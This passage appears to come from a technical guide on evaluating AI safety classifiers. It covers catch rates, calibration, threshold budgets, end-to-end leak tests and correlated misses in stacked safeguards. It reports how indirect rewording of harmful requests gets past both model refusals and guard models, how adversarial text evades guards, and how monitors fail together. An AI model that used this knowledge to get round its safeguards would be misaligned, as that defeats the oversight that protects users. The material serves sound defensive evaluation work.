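The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of prompts. About 73% of the unsafe prompts, and all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. Harsh and colleagues labelled a fragment unsafe if Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, scored it above 0.5 on any of seven measures. The overall catch rate therefore largely reflects agreement with Perspective API.

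HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests for harmful help, together contain only 257 prompts, or 0.6% of the unsafe total. Qwen Guard caught 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the other four models in the top five caught all of them. If the four datasets had equal weight, Qwen Guard would fall to last among those five, with an average catch rate of 82%, and Nemotron Safety would lead with 90%.

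In Harsh and colleagues' figures for each dataset, Nemotron Safety comes second among the top five on RealToxicityPrompts but fourth on the other three datasets combined. This suggests that the rankings change between the two, although the paper reports that they stay consistent. The benchmark also leaves out BeaverTails' items on terrorism and weapons, so it offers little evidence about the requests an operator would most want to stop.

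The paper's "threshold sensitivity" test varies the toxicity score at which a prompt counts as unsafe, from 0.3 to 0.7, while the guards' decisions stay the same. Raising the score lowers the unsafe share of the prompts from 90.6% to 24.5% and Qwen Guard's precision from 96.5% to 33.8%. The test shows how strongly precision depends on the labels and the base rate. It doesn't show how the guards would perform at stricter decision thresholds, although its name could suggest that it does.

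Results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b vary even more. OpenAI reports an F1 of 82.9% on its 2022 moderation dataset and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, but the model's F1 in the 14-model benchmark is 38.0%. The written policy given to the model could explain part of the gap, because OpenAI used its own policies. In the 14-model benchmark, the model caught only 9% of the profanity, which many policies would allow. OpenAI's scores don't show how the model would do at a strict budget, because OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate with them.

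OpenAI also gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The 20b model answered 43.6% of items correctly, the larger 120b model 46.3%, and OpenAI's internal model 52.2%. This test is much harder than the one behind the F1 scores, so lower figures are to be expected. A model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

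Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* averages F1 over three equally weighted datasets, then reports catch rates and the share of safe content allowed. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, made the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards were among those tested, but describes the analysis as independent.

Weighting the datasets equally prevents the largest from dominating the average, but it makes each of XSTest's 450 prompts count about 11 times as much as one of ToxicChat's 5,083. The average also combines F1 scores from datasets with different base rates. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score an F1 of about 0.13 on ToxicChat, where roughly 7% of prompts are toxic, and about 0.62 on XSTest.

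Even the wording of the question can change a general-purpose model's result. Hu asked models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone, then swapped the letters. In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap turned a model that mostly raised false alarms into one that mostly missed harm, or the reverse.

The best choice of model also depends on the base rate. Hu finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the open general-purpose models when harmful content is rare, although it misses 54% of harmful items. At the invented service's base rate, however, OLMo would never be the best option. Hu's figures imply that flagging nothing would have a lower cost than using OLMo until a miss cost about 200 times as much as a false alarm, and that a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, would have a lower cost than OLMo above that ratio.

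### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. Of the items that it scores near 0.8, for example, about 80% should be harmful. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort items into bins by the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, then compare that confidence with how often the verdicts are correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

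All six open general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, converts each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. Llama-3.1-8B needed a T of 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. The correction reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so if the operator resets the threshold to the same false-positive budget, the classifier flags the same items as before. Good calibration also doesn't imply a good catch rate. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the models that Hu ranked, but it missed more than half the harmful items.

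Calibration on a test set may not hold on live traffic either, because the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm on a test set that is half harmful. On the invented service, where one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the same score would mean a chance of about 0.9%, assuming the score distributions for harmful and harmless items stay the same. Setting the threshold with harmless traffic avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

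Operators can also use a model's confidence to decide which items a person should review. When Hu removed the half of the items that each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's error rate was still 24.7%, because many of its errors were in the half it was more confident about.

### Why a good F1 may not survive a strict threshold

A threshold is useful only if the classifier gives a range of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares ResponseGuard, Na's small classifier for text and images, with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. ResponseGuard's F1 score for detecting harmful responses was 77.3, close to GuardReasoner-VL-3B's 76.6. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, and GuardReasoner-VL-3B took about 10 seconds.

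The reasoning guard scored 99.8% of items at almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na limited it to flagging 1% of harmless items, its catch rate fell to about a tenth of the original.

Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and a score of 0 to everything else. It can flag everything that scores 1, with a false-positive rate of 10%, or it can flag nothing, so no threshold gives a rate of 1%. The operator could meet the 1% limit by flagging a random tenth of the items that scored 1, but the catch rate would fall from 80% to 8%. F1 wouldn't reveal the problem because researchers usually calculate it from the guard's ordinary verdicts.

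Averaging the guard's verdicts over several runs probably wouldn't produce many more intermediate scores here, since Na found that rerunning the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text.

Na reports that ResponseGuard's scores are much better spread, with a calibration error of 4.3%. That should make ResponseGuard easier to tune, but Na doesn't give its catch rate at the 1% budget. The study therefore shows a serious weakness in one reasoning guard, but not how much better ResponseGuard is. Na also cites similar findings about other reasoning models.

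ResponseGuard can also check an answer after every sentence as the chatbot writes it. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each of ten checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would interrupt 9.6% of harmless answers. An operator who uses repeated checks should set the false-alarm budget for the whole answer, using the highest score from any check.

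### Misses made with high confidence

Some missed items score just below the threshold, while others score near zero. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied this difference in three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an application gives to a language model. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then applied the same threshold to several other kinds of text.

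Biswas measured how confident detectors were when they missed attacks by averaging 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. Biswas calls this average "severity", but it does not measure how much harm an attack could do. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. For every combination with enough misses to measure, the average confidence was at least 0.99.

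The threshold affects this figure. If a detector's threshold were 0.05, every miss would have a confidence above 0.95 by definition. Reports of confidence on misses should therefore include the threshold. There were only 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four of them.

The ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), computed over all items, can easily be low even when a classifier makes confident misses. On one kind of attack, a detector's ECE was 0.062 over all items but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Biswas explains this by showing that m confident misses among N items can add at most m / N to the overall error. On the invented service, all 295 daily misses could add at most 0.00003.

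Prompt-injection detectors do a different job from harmful-content classifiers, so the same pattern may not hold for both. But an operator can check by listing the scores of missed severe items. If many of the invented service's 20 missed severe exchanges scored just below the threshold, raising the false-positive budget slightly would catch them. If they all scored near zero, lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would flag a large share of harmless traffic. A cascade that sends only exchanges with middling scores to a stronger model would miss them too.

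## Measuring what gets through the whole system

Until now, the classifier has been the invented service's only safeguard, so every severe exchange it missed reached the user. Most real services also train the model to refuse harmful requests. A harmful request then leaks only if the classifier misses it and the model answers it, so the classifier's catch rate alone no longer determines the number of leaks, even for severe items.

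Suppose the model would refuse 30 of the day's 50 severe requests and answer the other 20. The classifier still flags 30 of the 50:

| | Model would refuse | Model would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Missed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Two new rates follow from this table:

- catch rate on answered requests = answered requests flagged / all answered requests = 4 / 20 = 20%
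- joint leak rate = answered requests missed / all harmful requests = 16 / 50 = 32%

The joint leak rate also equals the share of requests the model answers (40%) times the share of those the classifier misses (80%).

Of the 30 requests the classifier caught, the model would have refused 26 anyway. Another classifier might catch 14 of the requests the model would refuse and 16 of those it would answer. Its catch rate would also be 60%, but only four requests a day would get through instead of 16.

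Flagging a request that the model refuses prevents no leak on that occasion, but it still has some value. Models respond with some randomness, so a request refused once may be answered on the next attempt. Flags can also reveal users who keep trying. OpenAI, for example, scans conversations with ChatGPT agent to find and ban people who try to create biological threats.

### Karne's test of seven classifiers

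In September 2026, Karne measured catch rates separately for requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. The study began with 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. A language model rewrote them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The versions asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the harmful aim. Two AI judges checked that each request's intent stayed the same across versions. Two people then reviewed a sample of 100 and found the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases.

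Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. An AI judge labelled most responses as complying, refusing or deflecting. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly, 71 when worded directly and 340 when worded indirectly. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer one.

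The softer wording still led to harmful answers. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 requests, both flagged at least one answer as harmful.

The seven classifiers were four text guards, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with averages for known harmful and harmless requests. All seven read only the request, and each used a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The catch rates below are for the indirect wording. The last column covers the 344 requests whose answer depended on wording.

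| Classifier | Catch rate, refused requests | Catch rate, answered requests | Leaks among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every classifier did better on the requests that Gemma refused than on those it answered. The attention probe had the highest catch rate on refused requests but came fifth on answered ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged roughly 94 of the indirect requests, but Gemma would have refused about 80 of those 94 anyway. Gemma alone answered 52.6% of the indirect requests at least once, and adding Llama Guard 3 reduced the joint leak rate only to about 50%.

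A looser threshold reduces leaks but flags more harmless prompts. When allowed to flag 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests, compared with 177 at 1%. At 0.1%, the invented service's limit, it missed 298, and Qwen3Guard missed all 344. WildGuard's leaks at 1% also rose from 177 to 258 when Karne set the threshold using harmless prompts from a different collection of chatbot conversations.

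The gap likely arises because both Gemma and the classifiers treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between blunt and indirect versions of the same requests. Karne then added that difference to the guard's activations as it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The text stayed the same, but the share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Random changes of the same size had no effect. This was one experiment on one guard, and Karne describes the result as consistent with the explanation, not proof of it.

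Training can narrow the gap. After fine-tuning on harmful requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 98% of the answered requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same requests in their original wording. An operator who checked false positives only on ordinary traffic could have missed the higher rate.

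Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced the 16% to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests. But it still flagged 9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words, compared with 0.4% before any fine-tuning.

For a fixed model and set of requests, the joint leak rate and the catch rate on answered requests rank classifiers in the same order. But when the model's answers change, one rate can improve while the other worsens. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55% of answered requests when they were worded indirectly and only 39% when they were worded directly. Yet the joint leak rate was about 24% for indirect requests and 7% for direct ones, because Gemma answered far fewer of the direct requests. The joint leak rate is therefore the better measure of the whole system.

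### How far the result applies

Karne repeated the test of the text guards with only one other target model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen was more compliant than Gemma, and it answered 470 requests only when they were worded more softly. The guards missed between 195 and 422 of these. However, gpt-oss-safeguard caught almost the same share of the indirect requests that Qwen refused as of those it answered, so the size of the gap between these catch rates depends on the target model as well as the classifier.

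Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models. They asked whether classifiers that read a model's activations detect harm better than the model's own refusals do. For a fair comparison, they set each classifier to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. With π for the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and h_ref and h_ans for the classifier's catch rates on refused and answered prompts:

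classifier's advantage = (1 − π) × h_ans − π × (1 − h_ref)

The first term counts prompts that the model answers but the classifier catches, and the second subtracts prompts that the model refuses but the classifier misses. In a service that uses both safeguards, the second term disappears because the model still refuses those prompts. However, the service then has false alarms from both.

Classifiers that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32%. But the classifiers' scores closely followed the model's decision to refuse. Part of their advantage also came from mislabelled replies. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so they counted a refusal in unusual words as an answer. Classifiers that read the activations at the end of the request depended less on the model's decision, but they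 caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

Karne's results may not apply to classifiers that read the answer. A harmful answer can be much easier to recognize than the indirect request that led to it, which is one reason to expect an exchange classifier like the one Cunningham and colleagues built to let fewer harmful answers through. But a classifier that reads the answer can learn from its training data to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety, even when the same response contains harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines two datasets for training such classifiers and finds that, among responses to harmful prompts, refusal phrases appear almost only in those labelled harmless.

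The definition of "answered" also affects the numbers. A model that answers a request 8.3% of the time has a 50% chance of answering at least once in eight attempts. Karne's counts therefore describe what a persistent user could obtain, and the leak rate for a single attempt would be lower. However, the AI judge probably undercounted answers, because human reviewers found that many of the responses it called deflections had complied.

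The study provides the least evidence about the most dangerous requests. Karne dropped 29 requests, mostly about biology, because the model used to reword the requests refused them.

### Chained classifiers

Services can combine classifiers in a chain or a stack. A chain, the simplest kind of cascade, blocks an item only if both classifiers flag it, so it can't catch more than either would alone. A stack blocks an item if any classifier flags it, so it can catch more than a single classifier would, but it also raises more false alarms.

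The biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent form a chain. OpenAI published these results for its two stages:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other topics | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test items | Resemble production traffic | Hard cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | From biology experts |
| Catch rate (recall) | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
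| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

Because the test sets differ, the product of the two catch rates (0.80) isn't the chain's catch rate. The correct calculation, for dangerous items only, is:

chain's catch rate = share that the first stage flags × share of those that the second stage flags

The 0.960 can't serve as the first factor because it is the catch rate for all biology content, most of which is presumably harmless. It also largely reflects OpenAI's choice of threshold, which had to catch at least 95% of that content. The first stage may forward nearly all the dangerous material if it mostly misses passing mentions of biology, but it could lose far more than 4% of dangerous requests if it mostly misses the ones that don't look like biology.

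Even if both rates came from the same dangerous items, multiplying them would assume that the two stages make unrelated errors. Without that assumption, the chain's catch rate could be anywhere from 79.8% to 83.8%. The chain loses an item when either stage misses it, so the catch rate would be highest if the second stage also missed everything the first stage missed. The range is narrow, so the difference between the test sets is the bigger problem here.

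The model's refusals add another layer, and multiplying rates can mislead here too. Without the classifiers, the agent gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the prompts from expert testers. Multiplying this by a 20% miss rate for the chain gives a leak rate of 2.4%, but the true rate on these prompts could be anything from 0 to 12.1%, because the chain might catch all of those unsafe responses or none of them.

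Readers should check which layers a published figure covers. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without the other safeguards. By that estimate, 466 outputs per million would violate the policy, but the other safeguards should stop some of them.

### When safeguards miss the same items

Suppose two safeguards check the same item, and either can stop it. With m₁ and m₂ for their miss rates, the share that both miss is:

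joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂, if their misses are independent

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, with ρ for the correlation between the misses:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The invented service's classifier misses 40% of severe requests, and its model answers 40% of severe requests. If the two failures were independent, 16% of severe requests, or eight a day, would be both missed and answered. The actual number is 16 a day, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.67 between the two failures.

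Karne's data show the same effect. The attention probe flagged 45% of the indirect requests, and Gemma answered 52.6% of all the indirect requests. If the probe and Gemma had failed independently, 29% of the requests would have been both unflagged and answered. But the probe flagged only 22% of the requests Gemma answered, so the actual share was about 41%.

Safeguards can have correlated misses even if they work in different ways, because some items are harder for all of them. Suppose half of a test set is blunt and half indirect. Each of two classifiers misses 5% of the blunt items and 55% of the indirect ones, and within each half their misses are independent. Each classifier misses 30% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives an estimate of 9% of items missed by both. The actual share is about 15%.

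Alotaibi and Ahmed found evidence of this in a stack of seven safeguards. Among pairs that didn't include the guard classifier, 71% of the association between failures disappeared once they accounted for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful content. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) reports that two AI judges of proposed agent actions each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, instead of the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a judge was paired with fixed rules, their errors were close to independent.

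A measured correlation makes the calculation more accurate, but the assembled system may still behave differently, for example because one safeguard alters the prompt before it reaches the next. Wherever Alotaibi and Ahmed's results were precise enough to compare, the leak rate they calculated from separate tests was lower than the one they measured by attacking the whole stack. In one comparison, they also predicted from separate tests that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

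### Stacking classifiers on one false-positive budget

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers as stacks. With each classifier at its own 1% threshold, the best pair was WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With a looser threshold that also flagged 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the pair's improvement came from flagging more prompts.

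When Karne limited each pair of classifiers to flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair beat the best single classifier. The best pair missed 163 harmful requests, and a stack of all seven classifiers missed 184. When the two classifiers' rankings of each request were averaged instead, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 133, but no other pair missed fewer than 153.

Karne attributes this to the classifiers missing the same kinds of requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than independent errors would predict, but the shared budget seems to matter more. To flag only 1% between them, both classifiers need stricter thresholds, so each misses more on its own. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard at those thresholds, even independent errors would have left 149 leaks, hardly fewer than 153.

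The differences of a few leaks are uncertain because nearly all of gpt-oss-safeguard's scores are close to 1, so numerical noise decides some of its verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, and Karne used a majority vote over three runs. An operator considering a second classifier should first check how much a looser threshold on the existing one would achieve with the same number of false alarms.

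### Running an end-to-end test

An end-to-end test sends requests through the complete service and measures what the user receives. *SoK* (2025), a framework for evaluating guardrails, defines attack success in this way: an attempt succeeds only if the model and its guardrail together fail to stop it. A test for severe leakage could run as follows:

1. Set up the service exactly as users encounter it, with the same model, system prompt, classifiers, thresholds and tools. Leave out safeguards that act only afterwards, such as the offline detection in OpenAI's current system, because the user already has the content by then.
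2. Take severe requests with settled labels, write each in several wordings, and send every version several times.
3. Grade everything that reaches the user against the original request. If the service sends flagged requests to a weaker model, grade that model's answers too. Also grade any text that appears before a block takes effect. OpenAI acknowledges that users of its agent could briefly see disallowed biology content outside a final answer that the system then blocked.
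4. Record each safeguard's decision on every attempt. When a classifier blocks a request, run the model on it privately to find out whether it would have answered.
5. Send harmless traffic through the same setup. Count both the classifiers' blocks and the model's unnecessary refusals, and measure the delay that the safeguards add.

The leak rate should come directly from what users received in step 3. The separate decisions in step 4 help explain the rate by showing whether the classifier mostly catches requests that the model would refuse anyway.

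The report should give the share of attempts that leaked and the share of requests that leaked at least once. If the operator of the invented service sent 50 severe requests eight times each, harmful content might reach the user in 60 of the 400 attempts, or 15%. If those 60 leaks came from 16 different requests, a user willing to try each request eight times could get harmful content from 32% of the 50 requests.

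## Choosing a measure for severe misses

An end-to-end test gives the operator a list of harmful items, each with a severity grade and a record of whether it reached the user. The operator can reduce that list to a number in several ways, and the choice can change which of two classifiers scores better.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we again assume that the classifier is the invented service's only safeguard, so every miss is a leak. The operator is considering replacing the current classifier, A, with B, which also flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

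| Severity tier | Harmful items a day | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 90 (1%) |
| Medium | 950 | 95 (10%) | 57 (6%) |
| Severe | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 295 (2.95%) | 177 (1.77%) |

B lets through 118 fewer harmful items a day, but ten more severe ones. The comparison is fair only because the false-positive rates match.

### Miss rates by tier

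The simplest measure of severe misses is the miss rate within the severe tier, the tail leakage rate from the first section. An operator can calculate the same rate for every tier, as in the table above. Other fields use the same idea. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a "high-severity recall", the catch rate on near misses and collisions alone.

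This measure doesn't require a judgement about how many mild leaks equal one severe leak. For a given set of severe items, a classifier can improve its severe rate only by catching more of them, so B can't make up for its ten extra severe misses by doing better on milder content. However, the measure treats all severe items as equally bad, and an operator can lower the rate without improving the classifier by filling the severe tier with bluntly worded requests or by moving the tier's boundary.

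A's miss rate rises with severity, but this isn't always true of real classifiers. *BingoGuard* (2025), which sorts unsafe responses into four severity levels, found that moderation models generally detected the more severe responses better, with some exceptions. The paper suggests that training data may be the reason, since most of WildGuard's training examples are in the two most severe levels.

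In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they attacked five of the strongest guard models they tested. They modified harmful items by adding text designed to evade the guards, then measured how often the verdict changed to safe. Among items based on the EU AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often in the eight categories that the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, than in less strictly regulated ones, such as insurance bias. WildGuard hardly ever failed in the prohibited categories, although 31.5% of attacks across all the EU AI Act items got past it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the prohibited practices are easier to recognize and that developers train guards less thoroughly on the others.

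That result counts against assuming that severe items are always the hardest to catch, but it is narrow. "Severe" here means prohibited by one law, rather than able to cause mass casualties. The test included only items that all five guards had flagged before the attack, so it excluded any severe items that a guard missed from the start. Suppose a guard catches 60% of severe items and 98% of mild ones, and attacks then defeat 5% of the severe catches and 30% of the mild ones. The guard is far more robust on severe items, but under attack it still catches only 57% of them, compared with 69% of mild ones.

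Some earlier results suggest the opposite, such as Lakera Guard's lower catch rate on CBRN prompts than on hacking prompts. An operator therefore can't infer the severe miss rate from the miss rates in other tiers.

### The worst category

Another option is to report only the highest miss rate:

worst-category miss rate = the largest value of (missed items in a category / all harmful items in it)

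If the categories are severity tiers, the result is 40% for A and 60% for B. More often the categories are subjects, and scores can differ widely between them. On items based on Instagram's policies, the guards that Kang and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

A team can improve its worst-category miss rate only by improving the weakest category, so the rate is useful for deciding what to work on next. But the weakest category may not be the most dangerous. The rate also depends on how the operator defines the categories. If the operator of the invented service merged the medium and severe tiers, A would miss 115 of 1,000 items in the combined tier, and its worst-category miss rate would fall from 40% to 11.5%.

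When a test has many small categories, the worst one will look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 10% in each of 20 categories, and the test has 30 items per category, about as many as BELLS has per subject. The worst category will show a miss rate of about 21% on average, and there is a 78% chance that at least one category will show 20% or more. With five categories, the worst would average about 17%, and with 50 categories about 24%, so a more detailed breakdown makes the same classifier look worse. Larger samples reduce this effect, and with 300 items in each of the 20 categories, the worst would average about 13%.

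An operator can check for this by simulating the test with every category set to the overall miss rate and seeing how high the worst category's rate usually is. The operator should also retest the worst category on fresh items. In the example, its miss rate would fall to about 10% on average even if nobody had changed the classifier, so a team that had tried to fix the category could easily mistake the drop for success.

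A less extreme approach is an average that gives low scores extra influence. HiveTrace, which publishes a leaderboard of guard models, combines datasets on the same topic with a harmonic mean, then combines topics with a geometric mean. For A's catch rates of 98%, 90% and 60%, the ordinary mean is 82.7%, the geometric mean 80.9% and the harmonic mean 79.0%.

HiveTrace overstates the weakest dataset's effect by saying that it defines a topic's score. The score is a harmonic mean, so nine datasets at 100% and one at 50% would give 91%. The leaderboard gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and HiveTrace warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

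### Severity-weighted leakage

Severity-weighted leakage combines all the tiers but counts severe items more heavily. With w for the weight of an item's tier:

severity-weighted leakage = (sum of w over missed items) / (sum of w over all harmful items)

With weights of 1, 10 and 100, A's result is:

(180 × 1 + 95 × 10 + 20 × 100) / (9,000 × 1 + 950 × 10 + 50 × 100) = 3,130 / 23,500 = 13.3%

The robot navigation study reports one minus this quantity, which it calls the "cost detection rate".

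The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weights (low, medium, severe) | A | B | Share of A's weighted leakage from severe items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.95% | 1.77% | 7% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 18% |
| 1, 8, 24 | 8.0% | 7.1% | 34% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 13.3% | 15.6% | 64% |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 34.7% | 50.6% | 95% |

B is better in the first three rows and worse in the last two. As the severe weight grows, the result approaches the severe miss rate of 40% for A and 60% for B.

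The second and third sets of weights come from published medical benchmarks. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which tests how language models triage patients in Nigerian primary care, uses 1, 2 and 4. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests medical advice, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. Its developers compared a range of weights and chose the ones that gave the most stable rankings, but that stability isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

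Since nobody knows the right weights, an operator can report the severe-leak weight at which the decision changes. If a low-tier leak counts as 1 and a medium one as 10, B is better until a severe leak counts as 47, and A is better above that. Most readers could say whether a severe leak should count as more or less than 47, even if they disagree on the exact weight. For leaks that could help someone build a biological weapon, 47 is surely too low.

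With weighted leakage, improvements in one tier can offset failures in another. If A caught every low and medium item, its weighted leakage would fall from 13.3% to 8.5%, even though it would miss the same 20 severe items. Weighted leakage also depends on the mix of severities in the test set. If the set contained 500 severe items instead of 50, and A still missed 40% of them, A's weighted leakage would rise to 30.8%. Operators should compare weighted results only between classifiers tested on the same mix.

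Heavier weights for severe cases can also inflate the score of a model that treats every case as severe. Suppose a triage test had equal numbers of patients in three classes, weighted 1, 2 and 4 in order of urgency. A model that referred everyone immediately would be right a third of the time but would score 57%. *IyawoBench v2.0* includes this policy as a baseline, so readers can see how much of a model's score it would get.

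### An example from privacy testing

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a severity-weighted leakage rate to test nine AI agents on business tasks that involve several software tools. It counts a leak when an agent passes a private fact to a tool that doesn't need it, for example by putting a patient's medical condition in a payment note. The rate weights each fact by its sensitivity, then divides the weighted leaks by the weighted opportunities for a leak. The same formula can be applied to harmful content if harmful items replace opportunities.

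On 1,150 synthetic tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were practically tied, leaking at 18.40% and 18.50% of the opportunities. With severity weights, the rates were 19.41% and 18.55%, so GPT-5.5 did worse. On 1,000 tasks adapted from other benchmarks, GPT-5.5 leaked less (10.21% against 10.91%), and the weights widened its lead (10.08% against 11.53%). The results therefore don't show that either agent is generally better at protecting the most sensitive facts.

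Hu and colleagues also compare the weighted and unweighted rates to see what kind of information leaks. When the weighted rate is higher, the leaks are concentrated among sensitive facts. In support tickets, the worst destination for leaks, the weighted rate was lower (48.4% against 51.4%), so the agents leaked milder facts more readily. For classifier A, the gap between 2.95% and 13.3% suggests that its misses are concentrated in the higher tiers.

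The paper doesn't list the numerical severity weights, so readers can't check whether other reasonable values would change the order. Hu and colleagues did test a different set of weights, which they use to combine the severity-weighted rate with four other rates into an overall index. Raising the severity-weighted rate's share of the index from 20% to 50% barely changed the ranking of the agents, but the severity weights stayed the same throughout the test.

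### Mean harm and high quantiles

An operator can report the mean harm per harmful item instead of a rate. An item's harm is zero if the classifier caught it and its severity weight if it leaked. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, A's leaks have a total harm of 3,130, or a mean of 0.313 across 10,000 harmful items.

The mean also equals the leak rate times the average severity of the leaks, which for A is 2.95% × 10.6. Jin and colleagues report both factors for each model because severity alone is misleading. If A missed another 1,000 low-tier items, the average severity of its leaks would drop from 10.6 to 3.2, even though the classifier would be much worse. They also point out that the product measures expected harm only if the severity scale is linear, so that a score of 100 means twice the harm of a score of 50.

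Mean harm only loosely limits the number of severe leaks. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that an average can stay within a limit while a given share of items exceeds some threshold, as long as the share times the threshold is below the limit. A's mean of 0.313 could also come from 31 severe leaks and 30 low-tier ones, which would be a severe miss rate of 62%. It could not come from 32 severe leaks, because their harm alone would total 3,200, more than A's total.

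A high quantile describes the tail more directly. The 99th percentile of harm is the smallest value for which at least 99% of harmful items have that much harm or less. The table gives several percentiles for A and B, along with the mean harm of their worst items.

| Harm per harmful item (weights 1, 10, 100) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.313 | 0.366 |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 1 |
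| 99.9th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 6.26 | 7.32 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 28.0 | 35.8 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

At the 99th percentile, B looks ten times better than A, although it leaks 50% more severe items. The percentile reaches 10 only if more than 100 of the 10,000 items are medium or severe leaks, and A has 115 such leaks while B has 87. The percentile doesn't reflect how severe the worst leaks are, so A's would still be 10 if it leaked all 50 severe items.

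An operator who sees the results first can therefore choose a percentile that favours either classifier or neither. Adding easy items to the test also changes the result. If the test included another 10,000 harmful items and A caught them all, A's 99th percentile would drop from 10 to 1.

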